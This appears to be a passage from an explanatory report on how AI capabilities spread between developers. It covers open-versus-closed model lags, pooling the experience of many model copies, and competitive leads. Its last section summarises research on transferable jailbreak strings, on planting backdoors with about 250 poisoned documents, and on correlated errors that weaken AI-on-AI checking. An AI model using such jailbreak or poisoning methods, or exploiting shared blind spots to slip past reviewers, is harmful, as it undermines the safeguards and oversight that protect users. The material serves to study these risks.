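| Task length, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Overall ranking, 凤凰网 | December 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Earlier frontier scores, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| Cybersecurity, Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
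| Cybersecurity, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The delay depends on the task. In one test of designing a web page on the first attempt, the open-weight GLM-5.2, which cost $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which cost $50. But Stewart reports that when Epoch gave models tasks from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Scores on popular tests may therefore exaggerate how far an ability has spread, since developers can train for those tests.

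It is hard to say whether the delay is shrinking. Epoch AI previously found an average of three months and 7 index points, and later reported four months and 8 points, which Stewart describes as a slight widening since October 2025. By 1 September 2026 the gap was only 5 points, but Mozilla notes that it resets with every round of releases. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. For instance, a test written for the models of 2024 can't distinguish between two models that both get nearly everything right.

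A constant delay can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by this factor:

ratio = 2<sup>L/D</sup>

With Mozilla's figures, L is 4.4 months and D is 5.5 months, so the ratio is 1.74. If D fell to three months and L stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.8. To keep the ratio at 1.74, open-weight developers would have to catch up sooner.

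These comparisons start from a closed model's public release, which can come long after the developer first has the capability. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. If an open-weight model matched it four months after that release, the full delay would be eight months. But a rival may reach the same score through its own work, so some of the apparent spread may be independent discovery.

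Closed developers are closer to each other. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. If 8 points correspond to four months, a 3-point gap is about six weeks.

### Pooling what thousands of copies learn

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that sharing between copies could matter far more than anything a single copy learns. In 2025 he discussed the idea with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn any job. Patel's argument goes roughly like this:

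1. A developer builds a model that can learn a job from experience, as a person does.
2. Copies of it start work in many different jobs, and each copy learns its own.
3. The developer combines what all the copies have learned in one model.
4. That model can now do every one of those jobs. No person could, because people can't merge their minds.

Patel concludes that the result would effectively be superintelligent, even if the AI never improved its own design. Sutskever agreed that learning on the job is important and thought very rapid economic growth was possible. He was much less sure how rapid, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds.

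The numbers do look impressive. Suppose 10,000 copies each work for 8 hours a day, and a person works 2,000 hours a year:

10,000 × 8 = 80,000 hours a day

80,000 / 2,000 = 40 working years a day

A profession with 10,000 members also gains 40 working years of experience every day, but that experience is divided among its members, whereas the pooled model would have all of it.

Much of that experience would be repetition, however. If the most common situation in a job occurs four times as often as the second most common, nine times as often as the third, and so on, the number of different situations workers encounter grows roughly with the square root of their total hours. In a day, 10,000 copies would encounter about 100 times as many different situations as one copy, and a million copies about 1,000 times as many.

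Patel (2025) expects a similar pattern in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important the others had missed. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that research and physical work have much longer tails of rare events, so even the billionth copy could learn something new. The reader seems right about some jobs. The square-root figure depends entirely on how quickly situations become rarer, and nobody has measured that for most work.

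Forty years of work collected in one day are also very different from a 40-year career, because each copy has worked for only one day. That is too short to learn how a decision turned out six months later, or to build an advanced skill on a simpler one. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, writing that ten thousand researchers working for a year can't do what a hundred could do in a hundred years. The models that improved at Epoch's board game did so over ten playthroughs, each of which could build on the one before.

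AI researchers still disagree about how much parallel copies can achieve. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten describes a common belief that millions of AIs, each slightly better at research than any human, would make up for every other bottleneck. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says current models haven't had this effect because their weaker judgement and difficulty checking their own work still hold research back, even though they can write far more code than a person.

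Only about half of the real feedback that Li and colleagues examined was clear enough to use. Some clear feedback is useful in only one place. Patel gives the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looks like one. The answer depends partly on how that laboratory prepares its slides, so adding the lesson to a shared model could make that model worse in other laboratories.

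The total would shrink further because most of these copies would be working for businesses, whose data stay out of training by default. If half the customers gave permission and half of their feedback was clear, one day would still provide 10 working years of experience, down from 40.

The developer can train on all the jobs together, which may make forgetting less of a problem. But each day's experience still arrives after the previous day's, so the developer would need replay or something like it.

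Combining the updates is harder if every copy has changed its own weights. The merging experiments in earlier sections combined a handful of models, with some loss, and nobody has shown that averaging works for 10,000 different jobs. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to Patel that the agents could instead bring their experience back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them through distillation. The developer would then need only records of the work, or the agents' answers, to train a single set of weights.

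Cursor's live training is the closest thing to a real test of pooled experience. Its modest results suggest that current methods get fairly little out of a huge amount of experience. It isn't a fair test of Patel's argument, though, because that argument assumes a model that learns as well as a person.

### Does the developer with the most users pull ahead?

If models learned mainly from use, the developer with the most users would have the most to learn from. A better model would attract more users, whose feedback would improve it further. The Dwarkesh Podcast predicted in August 2026 that continual learning would therefore make being ahead more valuable.

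It also predicted that customers would find it harder to leave. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If the assistant had spent months learning how a company works, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Companies would try to avoid this dependence, but developers could offer discounts to those that allowed training on their data, or refuse to sell the best model to those that didn't.

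Large customers would probably benefit more than small ones. By the podcast's estimate, the chips running a model like DeepSeek V3 work efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations or tasks share the same weights at once. A large company could reach that number with its own staff and agents. One person with fully personal weights might need over 100 times as much computing per request, so individuals would probably have to rely on notes and adapters instead.

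Patel was more sceptical about runaway leads in December 2025. He expected the first version of continual learning to be imperfect, and thought rivals would soon work out how it was done. He noted that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, had done very little to reduce competition. He guessed that staff changing jobs, rumours and reverse engineering had cancelled them out.

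His two positions are compatible because one is about the first company to make some progress and the other is about a world where learning from use works well. Hanson had listed both forces in 2008, with cumulative advantage helping the leader stay ahead, and leaks of information and shared standards helping the others copy it. Yudkowsky accepted the list but gave the most weight to cumulative advantage and to systems that improve themselves.

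A simple equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let G be the leader's lead over a rival, in points on some scale of ability:

dG/dt = d + (k − c)G

Here k is the extra progress the leader makes each month, per point of lead, from having more users and better feedback. The rival closes a share c of the gap each month by imitation, and d is the ground the leader gains each month for other reasons, such as having more chips. If c is larger than k, the lead stops growing when it reaches d/(c − k). If k is larger, the lead keeps growing.

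For example, suppose d is 1, k is 0.05 and c is 0.175. The lead settles at 1/0.125 = 8 points, the same as the average gap Epoch measured between open and closed models. If the leader hid its models' reasoning and this lowered c to 0.10, the lead would grow to 20 points. If c fell below 0.05, the lead would grow without limit. So protections against distillation could matter a great deal even if they only slow rivals down.

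The evidence so far suggests that imitation has been stronger than the advantage of having more users. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and Anthropic shares the top of Epoch's index with OpenAI despite ChatGPT's much larger audience. Open-weight models have also become more useful. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. They say investors worry that models will become interchangeable and earn little profit.

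However, this evidence comes from a period when developers trained models mostly using public text, purchased data and training environments, which their rivals could also get. Private experience should be harder to copy. Distillation can still extract some of the resulting ability, but a rival has to know what to ask and may never think to ask about an unusual problem that one customer had.

Learning from use would be a particular problem for developers that give their weights away. Conversations with a downloaded model normally stay with whoever runs it, so the original developer may learn nothing from them and could lack the data to keep up, even if its model is very popular. Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Cursor's users improved Composer, but that didn't improve Moonshot's Kimi.

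The number of users might also not matter much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could design a better learning method inside a data centre, without being widely deployed. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, but it also works for string theory, so a method that learns from few examples would probably work for real jobs too. The leader's advantage would then be a method, which rivals might copy faster than they could collect years of private experience. Patel finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn could discover such a method. His objection has some force, but a researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it.

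### The same faults everywhere

Mistakes and weaknesses spread by the same routes as useful abilities. This matters most when people use one AI system to check another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the serious bugs in a program. If they err independently, only 0.1% of the bugs will be missed by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they are instances of one model and always miss the same bugs, 10% will be missed by all three, which is 100 times as many.

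Using models from different companies protects against shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answers to choose from, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs agreed more, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their developers and designs differed.

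Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct one, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But similar training text, shared data and distillation would also produce shared mistakes, so a company shouldn't treat a second model's approval as an independent check.

Weaknesses to attack can spread between models too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's models of the time, which the researchers couldn't inspect, but rarely on Anthropic's. The researchers suggested that the strings may have worked on OpenAI's models because one of the open models, Vicuna, had learned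 from ChatGPT's answers. If they were right, distillation had passed on a weakness along with the ability. Current models have better defences, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens now.

A model that pools its users' experience can also be attacked through that experience. A question raised on the Dwarkesh Podcast is how a developer would stop a user from planting a backdoor in the shared model. Having many honest users may not be enough protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant. But if the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant,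 adding more honest users won't make the attack harder.

Safeguards and repairs spread less reliably than abilities. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one in cybersecurity, anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals, as Semafor notes. A closed developer's restrictions may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for only four to seven months. A closed developer can repair a model by returning all users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model or for models that other developers have trained on its answers.

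Learning from use could make models more varied. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, there are fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all quite similar because they trained on roughly the same data, and they are likely to diverge as they learn from different experience. Pooling that experience would make them alike again. A developer could keep a few separately trained versions and use them to check each other, though each version would learn more slowly.
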